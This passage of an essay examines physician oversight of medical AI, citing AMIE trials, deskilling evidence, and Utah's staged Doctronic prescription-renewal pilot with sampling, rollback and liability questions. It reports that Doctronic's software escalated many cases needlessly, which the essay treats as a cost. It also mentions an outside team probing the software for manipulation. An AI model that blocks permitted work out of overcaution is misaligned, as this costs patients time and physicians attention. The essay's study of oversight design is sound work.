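Another result in the same paper shows what that would involve. On 70 published cases, o1-preview gave a better answer than the older GPT-4 in 17, a worse one in five, and an equally good one in 48. Using GPT-4's answers in those five cases would improve on o1-preview alone, but someone would have to be able to identify them. Always choosing GPT-4's answer would make the result worse in 17 cases and better in only five.

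### What happens when doctors and AI work together

In the 2024 experiment that drew most attention to this problem, fifty general physicians worked through six written cases, and half of the physicians had access to GPT-4. As Brodeur and colleagues restate the results, the median score was 74 percent for physicians without GPT-4, 76 percent for physicians with it, and 92 percent for GPT-4 alone. The physicians used GPT-4 as one resource among several, and nobody asked them to approve or reject a finished answer. The trial therefore shows that doctors gained little from a good tool when they could use it as they liked, but it doesn't measure *d* or *f*.

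On a second set of five cases, about how to manage a patient's care, GPT-4 alone scored 42 percent, physicians using it 41 percent, and physicians without it 34 percent. Adding a doctor lowered the score by 16 points where the model was strong and by 1 point where it was weak, roughly as the formula predicts. But the formula also leaves plenty of room for a good reviewer to raise a score of 42 percent, and the physicians did not. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that doctors "may unconsciously defer" to the AI's answer.

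The broadest evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. It pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The combination usually beat people alone, but on average it did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. Combining them improved the results when people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. The losses appeared mainly in tasks that required a decision, as the mandated reviews do, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains.

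Only a minority of those experiments were medical, and all predate current models. Participants ranged from doctors to volunteers recruited online, who had little reason to know when the AI was wrong. A trained reviewer who knows a tool's weaknesses might do better.

A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, also cited in the JAMA article, found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. That is weaker than the claim that physicians make AI worse. If a team only equals the AI, the physician's review wastes time but does not harm patients, and it might still be worth having if the errors it prevents are more serious than the ones it adds.

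Radiology is reportedly an exception because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there. The evidence for AI is also most mature in medical imaging. Topol (2026) writes in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* that randomized clinical trials have shown that AI makes image interpretation more accurate and complete.

### Google's test of physician oversight

Google's researchers have tested something much closer to what the mandates require. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, used a version of AMIE, a medical chatbot whose name stands for Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer. Actors played patients in 60 scenarios with known diagnoses. Each case went through four steps:

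1. AMIE interviewed the patient by text chat but could not give a diagnosis or any personal medical advice.
2. It wrote a note for a doctor with the patient's history, the possible diagnoses and a plan, and drafted a message to the patient.
3. An experienced primary care physician read the transcript and the note, edited them, and either sent the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.
4. Independent physicians graded the note as it stood before and after the edits.

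Early-career physicians, and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, also interviewed the same patients and wrote notes under the same rules. The overseeing physicians did not know whether a person or AMIE had written each note.

AMIE's leading diagnosis was right in 81.7 percent of scenarios, compared with 63.3 percent for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3 percent for the early-career physicians. The overseers accepted AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3 percent of scenarios. Their edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in about four of the 60 scenarios, worsened them in 13, and left the quality unchanged in the other 43. The same overseers improved the early-career physicians' diagnoses in about 12 scenarios and those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in about 10. They helped more often when the first draft was weaker, as the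 formula predicts.

Of the 17 edits that changed the quality of AMIE's diagnoses, four (about 24 percent) were improvements. That share fails the override test if all mistakes are equally harmful, but passes if missing an AI error is ten times as harmful as making a correct diagnosis worse. Because there were only 17 such edits, the true share could be anywhere from about 7 to 50 percent.

The grading may also have been unfair to the overseers. Many of their edits shortened AMIE's long notes, for example by deleting the reasons for a diagnosis, and a grader could mark the shorter version down even though no patient would be worse off. Vedadi and colleagues suspect that the usual standards for judging medical notes don't work for notes written by AI. They also report that the overseers reliably corrected details the AI had made up, and often added a test or arranged more urgent care. These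 changes could matter a lot to a patient without altering the diagnosis. In one scenario, AMIE missed the pain in the patient's upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

The overseers thought that about 40 percent of the sections they reviewed, across all the groups, needed a clinically significant edit, but the independent graders found no significant improvement from the edits to AMIE's notes. So an insurer that asks its reviewers whether their work makes a difference will probably get too favorable an answer.

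Overseeing AMIE took physicians about 60 percent as long as a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. AMIE saved them time by conducting the interview, but they described reviewing its work as mentally demanding. If their edits don't improve the decision, they are spending considerable time and effort only to sign off on it.

### AMIE with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) later tested AMIE outside simulation, with 100 patients at a Boston primary care clinic who chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, but none had to. Supervisors spoke up about three conversations, once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once because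 AMIE had placed a past operation in the future. Even with no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate of dangerous ones could be as high as 3 percent.

For the 98 patients who went on to see a clinician, the researchers read the charts eight weeks later to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE had ranked it first in 56 percent of cases and included it somewhere in its list in 90 percent. Physicians who did not know the source rated the overall quality of AMIE's diagnoses and the clinicians' as similar. They found no significant difference in how safe or appropriate the treatment plans were, but judged the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

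The clinicians saw the patient, usually had AMIE's transcript, and in about half of the cases made the final diagnosis themselves without a confirming test. It is impressive that AMIE came close without these advantages. But the clinicians' lead in practicality and cost-effectiveness is especially relevant to insurance, because utilization reviewers decide whether a service is worth providing to a particular patient, which is closer to judging a plan than to diagnosing a disease.

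The clinic's patients were not typical either. They had a single complaint, spoke English and used a computer, and the researchers excluded pregnancies, mental health problems and emergencies. Two patients dropped out because the reason for the visit listed on their chart was not what they wanted to discuss, which a reviewer who saw only the chart would not have known.

### What the evidence leaves out

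Robert Wachter, a physician whose book on medical AI was criticized in JAMA, accepts that AI will often outperform doctors when somebody has already selected and organized the facts. He doubts that it can get those facts from patients, who often do not know which details matter. In an Oxford study, AI did much worse when laypeople described a case to it than when it received the case in writing. Wachter published a reply by Emanuel and Baker-Butler in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). They point out that the laypeople were describing someone else's illness, so "the worst headache of their life" could become a bad headache. They also cite expert ratings of 159 simulated consultations, in which the AI system AMIE drew out the patient's complaint well 97 percent of the time and physicians did so 50 percent of the time.

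Emanuel and Baker-Butler's best reply is a study of 461 real visits. An AI questioned the patients online and recommended treatment. Physicians who could see its recommendations then made their own, which expert raters judged worse. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* lists some limits of this kind of evidence from virtual urgent care. The complaints were simple, mainly respiratory and urinary, the AI was not confident enough to make a recommendation in 21 percent of cases, and the expert raters knew which recommendations were the AI's. Physicians may also not read a recommendation they have access to. In 27 percent of survey responses from the Boston clinic, clinicians said they had not had a chance to look at AMIE's transcript or summary.

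A reader who commented on Prasad's post made the objection to written cases more sharply. In a simulated case, an expert has already checked every fact, so a doctor reviewing the AI's answer can correct only its reasoning. Real records contain false statements that clinicians have copied from note to note for years. The reader cites an experiment in which leading models repeated or elaborated on a planted false detail in 50 to 82 percent of their answers. If the reader is right, the simulations underestimate *d*, because they remove the errors that a doctor at the bedside would be best at catching.

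That defense works better for treating doctors than for insurers' reviewers. A treating doctor can press on the patient's abdomen or ask again when the pain began. An insurer's reviewer has only the record and would have to call someone who has examined the patient. A law that makes it easy to reach that person may therefore raise *d* more than one that requires reviewers to spend longer on the file.

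Brodeur and colleagues emphasize that their emergency department study tested only written information, although doctors also use what they see and hear. Xing also objects that nobody analyzed which patients the model failed. The model could perform well on average and still make more errors with older patients, people who don't speak English or people with unusual symptoms.

Suppose software is 98 percent accurate on 9,000 routine cases and 68 percent accurate on 1,000 unusual ones, which comes to 95 percent overall. Overall accuracy would fall to 92.75 percent if the reviewer in the table checked every case, but rise to about 96.3 percent if the reviewer checked only the unusual ones. Review can therefore lower average accuracy even when one group of patients badly needs it, so the three rates need to be measured separately for each group.

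Few of the studies measured whether patients got better. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji warns that doctors have learned over decades that better scores on process measures do not guarantee better health. He cites a randomized trial in Kenyan primary care clinics in which an AI assistant improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. This is a serious objection to the claim that AI alone would provide better care. It does not support the case for human review either, because clinicians in the trial were working with the AI and treatment failures still did not fall.

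One exception among the JAMA paper's examples is a 2023 trial in patients with type 2 diabetes. Patients who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Dosing insulin is a narrow task with quick, measurable feedback, whereas an insurer that wrongly refuses a scan may never find out what the scan would have shown.

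### Errors that every copy repeats

An accuracy rate also doesn't show how errors are distributed. If a thousand doctors each misjudge 1 percent of their cases, many of their mistakes will differ, so a patient who asks another doctor has a fair chance of a better answer. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistake on the same kind of case. Software that handles a million requests a year with 99 percent accuracy makes 10,000 errors, which could include wrongly refusing nearly every patient with one uncommon cancer. Another insurer using the same software would probably refuse those patients too.

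The formula undervalues review in this situation. When a reviewer catches a shared error and someone traces it to the software, the insurer can fix the software and reopen similar cases. One correct override could prevent or correct hundreds of errors, while a false override usually affects one patient. But this happens only if the insurer records the reasons for overrides and looks for patterns in them.

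Reviewers can also share errors with each other and with the software. They learn from the same textbooks and guidelines, and a model trained on doctors' decisions may reproduce their mistakes. In those cases, a reviewer would reach the same wrong answer even without seeing the software's recommendation, and the error would have to be found through outcomes or new research.

### How reviewers lose their skill

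The formula treats *d* as fixed, but a reviewer's ability may decline as she relies on the software. The best-known evidence of this deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for growths that could become cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four centers in Poland that started using AI to point out possible growths at the end of 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had the AI's help. The study compared only examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before the AI was introduced and 648 from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6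 to 10.5).

Each of these doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and three months is a short time to lose a skill. They may have searched less carefully once they were used to a machine pointing things out. Since the researchers compared two periods, differences between the patients or a busier schedule could also explain part of the drop. The study shows that performance without AI declined, but not why or whether the decline would last.

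If a reviewer's correct-override rate fell by the same proportion, about a fifth, from 50 to 40 percent, the break-even accuracy would fall only from 91 to 89 percent. The effect on patients would be larger. If the software made 10,000 recommendations to deny and 95 percent were correct, 300 wrong denials would get past her instead of 250. If her correct-override rate fell to 25 percent, 375 wrong denials would get past her, and the break-even accuracy would fall to 83 percent.

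Insurance reviewers may be at greater risk of losing their skills than the Polish doctors, who still performed every examination themselves. A physician who spends all day approving or rejecting finished recommendations rarely has to work out an answer alone. One who took the job straight after training might never learn to do that well.

An insurer could check for this by having reviewers decide a small share of their files before they see the software's recommendation. At 5 percent of a reviewer's 1,500 hours, that is 75 hours a year. A panel of specialists could grade some of those decisions each year, and a fall in accuracy on cases of similar difficulty would be an early sign of deskilling. Deciding files unaided might also slow the decline. The insurer could then compare the accuracy of the software alone, the reviewer alone and the two together on its own cases.

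## Reducing review in stages as evidence accumulates

If an insurer makes that comparison and finds that its software is more accurate alone than with a reviewer, the coverage mandates give it no way to withdraw the reviewer in stages. Utah is trying to do this for prescription renewals, using AI from a company called Doctronic. Physicians approve every renewal at first and are to check fewer as evidence of safety accumulates.

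The pilot runs in a regulatory sandbox, which is a temporary, supervised exemption from existing law that lets a company test a product. Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to grant such exemptions in any industry. The pilot began in December 2025, according to Deseret News (2026), and the state announced it on January 6, 2026.

### What the agreement permits

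The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The office, the company and the state's licensing division signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The division promises not to treat the software's renewals as unlicensed practice as long as Doctronic keeps to the agreement. It also promises not to discipline a clinician merely for being named as the prescriber on a renewal the AI decided. Patients keep their right to sue, and privacy law still applies.

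Utah cannot waive federal law. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signaled that it does not plan to intervene.

The agreement lists 192 eligible drugs, from ibuprofen and vitamin D to antidepressants, contraceptives, statins and blood thinners. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* lists 190. The agreement excludes controlled substances. A memo by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) also excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

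A request goes through four steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software looks up the patient's latest prescriptions in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records.
3. It asks about the condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent tests and new health problems.
4. It either sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.

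The software must pass a case on if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, conflicting information, or anything complex or outside the guidelines. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see when a renewal came from an AI and can also refer it to a physician. The software may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan, and patients can get only a limited number of refills before seeing a clinician.

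Washington State's insurance law also lets software approve requests but sends refusals to a human. However, when an insurer wrongly approves a scan, the main cost is usually money. A wrongly approved prescription renewal can keep someone on a drug that has begun to harm them, so approval, the answer Utah is automating, is more dangerous than refusal.

### The three phases

In phase one, a Utah-licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, the software sends renewals to the pharmacy and a physician reviews every one afterwards. In phase three, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

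Phase one covers the first 250 patients in total. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, described it as the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, but the signed text refers to "the first 250 patients processed through the system." *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in JAMA Health Forum, also gives the figure as 250 patients. Because the drug list has nine classes, a per-class threshold would have physicians check 2,250 prescriptions before the software acted alone, while a total of 250 patients averages about 28 per class.

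Reports also differ on phase two, which covers the next 1,000 patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check of 10 percent of cases. The agreement requires physicians to review every case, and an April 2026 letter from the state is consistent with that. The office's director could still amend the plan in writing.

### The first five months

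Doctronic's results for the first five months, which Fierce Healthcare summarizes, cover only phase one. The software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent. The first physician agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and asked for more information on the rest, which a second physician then reviewed. At least one physician found renewal appropriate in 97 percent of the cases where the software recommended it. Reviewers judged 31 percent of the escalations overly cautious.

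At these rates, the software would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests. The first physician would accept about 655 of these and question 65. The second physician would agree with the software on about 43 of the 65, leaving 22 that neither physician was ready to approve. The software would escalate the other 280 requests, about 87 of them needlessly. So it seems to err more often by being too careful, which takes up the patient's time and the attention of a company physician.

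The 97 percent figure overstates the software's performance. A second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the 91 percent of cases in which the first agreed, and had objected to one in 20, both physicians would have accepted the AI's recommendation in only about 86 percent of all cases. The 91 percent figure is a fairer summary, but it may also be too high because the physicians worked for Doctronic and presumably knew what the AI had recommended.

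The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a recent fall, it and the physician reviewing its notes might both approve a blood thinner because neither knew about the fall. The state's memo lists other information that a dispensing record may leave out, including laboratory results, blood pressure, a new diagnosis of kidney disease, and a hospital's decision to stop the drug. When the physician and the AI lack the same information, their agreement is weak evidence that the decision was right.

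Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small but doesn't report the number of cases. If the figures came from 250 requests, the software would have recommended about 180 renewals, and the 3 percent that neither physician approved would be about five. The true share could then be from 1 to 6 percent.

There is little independent evidence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, written about three months after launch, records no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. An outside team that tried to manipulate the software found possible weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office has begun its own review of the physicians' judgments, but no results appear to be public.

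In October, Utah signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test AI tools and report back, according to *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (Utah News Dispatch, 2026). *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported that outside evaluators arrived the same week. It is unclear whether any of these evaluators will examine Doctronic.

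The absence of serious incidents is weak evidence of how the software would perform alone. In phase one, a physician can stop a dangerous renewal before the patient takes any pills, so error-prone software with attentive physicians would also have a clean record. The relevant measure is how many of the software's recommendations would have caused serious harm if nobody had stopped them.

### What a clean record can prove

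Suppose physicians check 250 recommended renewals and find no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually treat a rate as implausible if it would produce such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a simple approximation, the rule of three:

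Highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Even after 250 cases with no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2 percent. At a million renewals a year, that would be 12,000 serious errors.

| Cases checked, with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 250 (phase one) | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 (phases one and two) | 0.24%, or 1 in 417 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
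| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

If physicians checked only 10 percent of cases in phase two, as Fierce Healthcare describes, the first two phases would produce 350 checked cases instead of 1,250, and the limit would be about 0.9 percent.

Even these limits are too favorable to the software. A request that it escalates cannot become a wrong renewal, so at Doctronic's reported escalation rate, 250 requests contain only about 180 useful cases, which raises the first limit to 1.7 percent. If physicians notice only half of the serious errors, that limit doubles. Patients who return every month for the same drug also add less evidence than new patients do.

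The rule also depends on the software staying the same. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the requests it now escalates. That may be sensible, given the 31 percent, but the newly approved cases would be ones the software had previously escalated as doubtful, and the clean record from before the change would not cover them.

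An average across drugs also doesn't establish the error rate for any particular one. With 250 patients and 192 drugs, some drugs will have no patients in phase one. An average class with no serious errors in 28 cases could still have a true serious error rate of about 10 percent, and a mistake in the class of blood thinners and related drugs can kill.

How much evidence is enough depends on how well the alternative performs. Physicians also make mistakes when renewing prescriptions, and the state's memo describes clinics where a covering doctor works through a queue of requests with little individual review. If serious errors occur in one human renewal in 1,000, then 3,000 AI renewals without a serious error would show that the software is probably no worse. Requiring 30,000 would hold it to a much higher standard and delay any benefit. The pilot has no comparison group of ordinary renewals,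 so it can't establish the human error rate.

Faster renewals could bring considerable benefits. The memo cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans a year die because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes about 30 percent of the problem to the difficulty of getting prescriptions. The pilot has not yet shown that faster renewals reduce the problem, and according to the status page, the state will measure most of the benefits in later phases.

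### The medical board asks for a suspension

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board demanded that the state suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. They also argued that renewing a prescription is itself a medical decision, because a doctor has to reconsider the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that check, they warned, a patient who keeps refilling may spend years on outdated treatment.

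The state refused the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). The heads of the licensing division and the AI office wrote that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the program already met the standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, that the AI office could change or cancel the pilot, and that the board's role was advisory. They invited board members to examine the data and comment on future proposals.

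This was a reasonable answer for phase one, but it doesn't address the medical board's greatest fear, a renewal that no physician sees in time. The reason for refusing will no longer apply once phase two begins. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon and that a board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the program. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the medical board, said, speaking for himself, that officials had essentially told members they had no say.

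The critics nevertheless influenced the pilot. After members of the state's medicine and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular drugs, the AI office proposed tighter rules in a May 6 memo. It wanted to remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list. Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which prevent clots, the software would have to ask patients about signs of bleeding, interacting drugs and planned procedures. If a patient answered yes to any of these questions, the software would have to send them to a physician. Patients on those drugs would also need a physician visit at about 90 days and current laboratory results on file.

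These proposals are hard to reconcile with the memo's other conclusions. The memo recommends against requiring access to a patient's full medical record, partly because the list already leaves out the drugs for which recent clinical data matter most. Yet it proposes requiring laboratory results for several drugs on the list. The office preferred that the software encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and record the reason if they declined both. Requiring full records could have excluded people without a regular doctor, about 22 percent of Utah adults by one estimate the memo cites.

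Physicians and pharmacists already knew that flecainide was risky, and the flecainide proposal did not follow a run of bad results. The pilot's statistics could hardly have exposed a problem with the drug, because few if any of the first 250 patients would have been taking it. This is a good argument for giving clinicians a formal role in choosing what enters a staged program, even if its later stages need fewer of them. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, told Fierce Healthcare that the office has since set up a joint working group with the medical board.

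### First-time prescriptions for acne

On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorized its AI to issue first-time prescriptions for acne. Nolla's AI has to decide whether to treat someone and with what, while Doctronic's software can only continue treatment that a clinician started.

Utah's pilot of AI-issued prescriptions reduces physician review in three stages, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it reaches the patient. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day. After that, physicians review a sample each week. WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reported that doctors must still review every case, which holds only until weekly sampling begins. *AI Starts Writing Acne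 Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (Vohnoutka, 2026) emphasized that patients need no visit. The two reports are compatible because a physician can review a prescription without seeing the patient.

After 100 cases without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still plausibly be as high as 3 percent. After 600, it could be as high as 0.5 percent. Those are weak guarantees, but the pilot limits how much harm an error can do. It covers only adults without severe acne, and only creams and other topical treatments. The software chooses from treatments approved in advance, using photographs of the face and answers to set questions. The wrong cream will usually cause irritation or fail to work, though a patient whose spot isn't acne could be diagnosed later as a result. For many people, a shorter trial of new acne prescriptions may therefore be safer than a longer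 trial of renewals that include blood thinners.

Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its recommendations in real cases. As with Doctronic's figures, this rate doesn't measure how serious the remaining disagreements were. But the state seems to have learned from its dispute with the medical board, because Nolla worked with the board before launch, and practicing physicians and dermatologists reviewed the design.

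The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises questions a state cannot settle. If the software is a medical device under federal law, it might have needed the FDA's permission first. She is also unsure whether an AI may prescribe at all or only licensed humans can.

### An earlier precedent in eye screening

The FDA had already let software make one medical decision alone. In April 2018 it authorized IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage that can cause blindness. A primary care clinic takes the pictures, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year. No clinician has to interpret the images.

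The company earned that authority in a single trial, without gradually withdrawing reviewers. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Specialists at an independent reading center used more detailed images to determine who had more than mild disease. The researchers decided in advance that the software had to identify at least 85 percent of those people and clear at least 82.5 percent of the rest. It identified about 87 percent and cleared about 90 percent.

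So the software misses roughly one in eight people with the disease, a far higher error rate than anyone would accept for blood thinners. It was still useful because many people with diabetes get no eye examination, the disease usually develops slowly, and a patient the software misses should be tested again in a year. A small trial can also measure errors this common. A trial of 900 people can show that a detection rate is close to 87 percent, but it could not rule out a fatal mistake in one case in 5,000.

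Utah's pilot lacks two features of this trial. The eye specialists reached their answers independently of the software, whereas Doctronic's physicians reviewed its AI's recommendations. Everyone also knew before the trial what result would count as failure.

Renewing 192 drugs is harder to test in one trial than answering a single question about a photograph, which is a reason to proceed in stages. Even so, Doctronic's physicians could decide a random share of requests before seeing the AI's answer, and the state could publish the standards the AI must meet to pass each stage.

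### What should trigger the next phase, and the way back

Under the agreement, phase two follows the first 250 patients. The state's letter to the medical board adds that Doctronic must first demonstrate "consistent safety," a term neither document defines. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in phase one, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no required level for any of these measures.

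Counting patients is simple and a company cannot dispute the number, but it makes the company's progress depend on how fast it signs people up. A better trigger would combine a minimum number of checked renewals for each group of drugs with a maximum rate of serious error, and would restart the count after a major software change. Vitamins could then move to sampling after a few hundred cases, while blood thinners stayed in phase one for years. A rarely used drug might never have enough cases, and physicians should then keep reviewing its renewals.

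The agreement doesn't specify who decides when to advance. In practice, the AI office appears to decide after consulting the licensing division, using data from Doctronic's own physicians. The state has emphasized that it has no financial interest in any company, but an office that exists to help bring AI products into use is not the obvious choice to judge when one is ready. Doctronic also benefits directly from a decision to advance. An outside panel of physicians and pharmacists could decide the disputed cases and recommend whether to advance, while the office kept the legal power to act.

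The largest omission is a rule that would automatically return the pilot to full review. Either side may end the agreement at any time for any reason, and the office can amend the plan, demand more reports or require Doctronic to fix a problem. But officials who see a worrying result in phase three would have to negotiate a change or shut down a service that patients may by then rely on for their medicine. They might hesitate to do either because of one or two cases.

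Sampling could also be slow to produce that result. Suppose Doctronic issues 10,000 renewals a month and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being seriously wrong. Physicians who check 5 percent will see 500 renewals a month and have about a 39 percent chance of finding a serious error. Checking 10 percent raises the chance to 63 percent. Complaints and pharmacists' referrals would have to catch many of the errors outside the sample.

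A state could specify in advance when full physician review would return. One serious error might restore it for that drug until physicians find the cause. A sudden rise in pharmacists' referrals might restore it for a whole class of drugs, and so might a new version of the software. These triggers would sometimes go off by chance. If the true rate of serious errors were an acceptable one in 1,000, there would still be a 63 percent chance of at least one among phase two's 1,000 patients. Some weeks of extra review after a false alarm would be less harmful than waiting for a second injury.

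Full review can resume only if enough physicians are available to do it. Suppose each check takes five minutes and a physician spends 125 hours a month on cases. Checking 5 percent of 10,000 monthly renewals then takes about 42 hours, a third of one physician's monthly casework. Checking all of them takes 833 hours, the casework of nearly seven physicians. A company that had let those physicians go to save money would have to stop issuing renewals until it hired more. The agreement does not require Doctronic to keep any physicians in reserve.

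As of this summer, the pilot was still in phase one. Its first 12 months ended in October, but the agreement allows one extension of up to a year. On December 1, Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) described the pilot as still running under a sandbox agreement.

Utah is drafting a permanent law for its 2027 session. According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft of November 24 defines meaningful review as a licensed provider's evaluation of "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. A review would not count if it covered only a sample, happened afterwards, or gave the clinician too little time or information to judge the case. By that definition, phases two and three involve no meaningful review, so software could operate in those phases only under a temporary agreement with the state, whether it had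 250 clean renewals or 30,000.

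## Assigning licences and liability when no clinician decides each case

In the later phases of Utah's pilot, software would renew prescriptions that no doctor had seen. If a renewal injured someone, the patient would want to know whom to sue, and the state would want to know whom to stop. A human-in-the-loop mandate settles both questions in advance, because a named professional makes each decision and can lose her license over it. Without that reviewer, a legislature has to find another way to assign liability and stop unsafe prescribing.

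### What a professional license does

A medical license permits a person to do things that would otherwise be illegal, and it makes that person answerable for each decision. A doctor has to pass examinations and train under supervision before she can practice alone. A patient can then sue her for taking less care than a reasonable doctor would, and a lawyer can question her under oath about her reasons. The state board can investigate her, restrict her practice or revoke her license. A national data bank records malpractice payments and board sanctions, so she can't easily hide them by moving to another state.

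Examination probably works better for software than for doctors, because a regulator can run a program on thousands of old cases in a day and repeat the test after every update. A regulator can also bar a faulty version easily, since switching it off stops every copy at once, though this also cuts off every patient who relied on it. Compensating patients who are harmed requires a company with enough money or insurance.

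Discipline and questioning are harder to replace. Software has no career to lose, so a penalty can deter only the company behind it, and only if it costs more than the safety work the company skipped. A doctor may give a self-serving account of her reasoning, but a lawyer can test it with further questions. A model can also explain its answer on request, but the explanation may not describe how the model reached that answer.

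### The moral crumple zone

The easiest substitute for having a clinician decide each case is to keep a person nominally in charge and blame them when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system may similarly absorb the moral and legal blame, protecting the technology, even if that person had little control over it.

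One of her cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but blaming only them leaves out the role of the automation, which had limited their practice and then returned control to them in an emergency.

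A physician who approves an insurer's AI recommendations all day seems to fit this description. If she spends ten minutes on each case and works 1,500 hours a year, she reviews 9,000 recommendations to deny. If 2 percent are wrong and she catches half of those, she approves 90 wrong denials a year. The software produced all 180 errors, but in California the treating doctor receives her name, not the names of the people who built the software. She did not choose the tool and probably does not set her own caseload.

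The best-known lawsuits, however, have been against the companies. Patients sued Cigna and UnitedHealth, and the Department of Labor sued UMR. This makes sense, since the companies designed the process and have the money. Suing the reviewer for malpractice would be difficult because she usually has no doctor-patient relationship with the person whose care she refuses.

A doctor who reviews claims for an insurer faces more risk to her licence than to her personal finances. In *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997), an Arizona appeals court held that the state medical board could review an insurance medical director's refusal to approve gallbladder surgery, because the refusal was a medical decision. A reviewer could therefore face discipline for a denial even if her employer gave her ten seconds to consider it.

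Elish's idea applies better to treating doctors. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* cites research in which people consistently saw the physician as most liable for a bad outcome involving AI, ahead of the health care organization, the vendor and the regulator. The research covers public opinion rather than verdicts, but juries are made up of people who hold such opinions.

### Knowing when to trust the software

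Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins, and two co-authors argue that this arrangement places "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians." Health care organizations expect doctors to use AI to avoid errors, but also to answer for every decision to follow or override it. Doctors often can't see how the system reached its conclusion.

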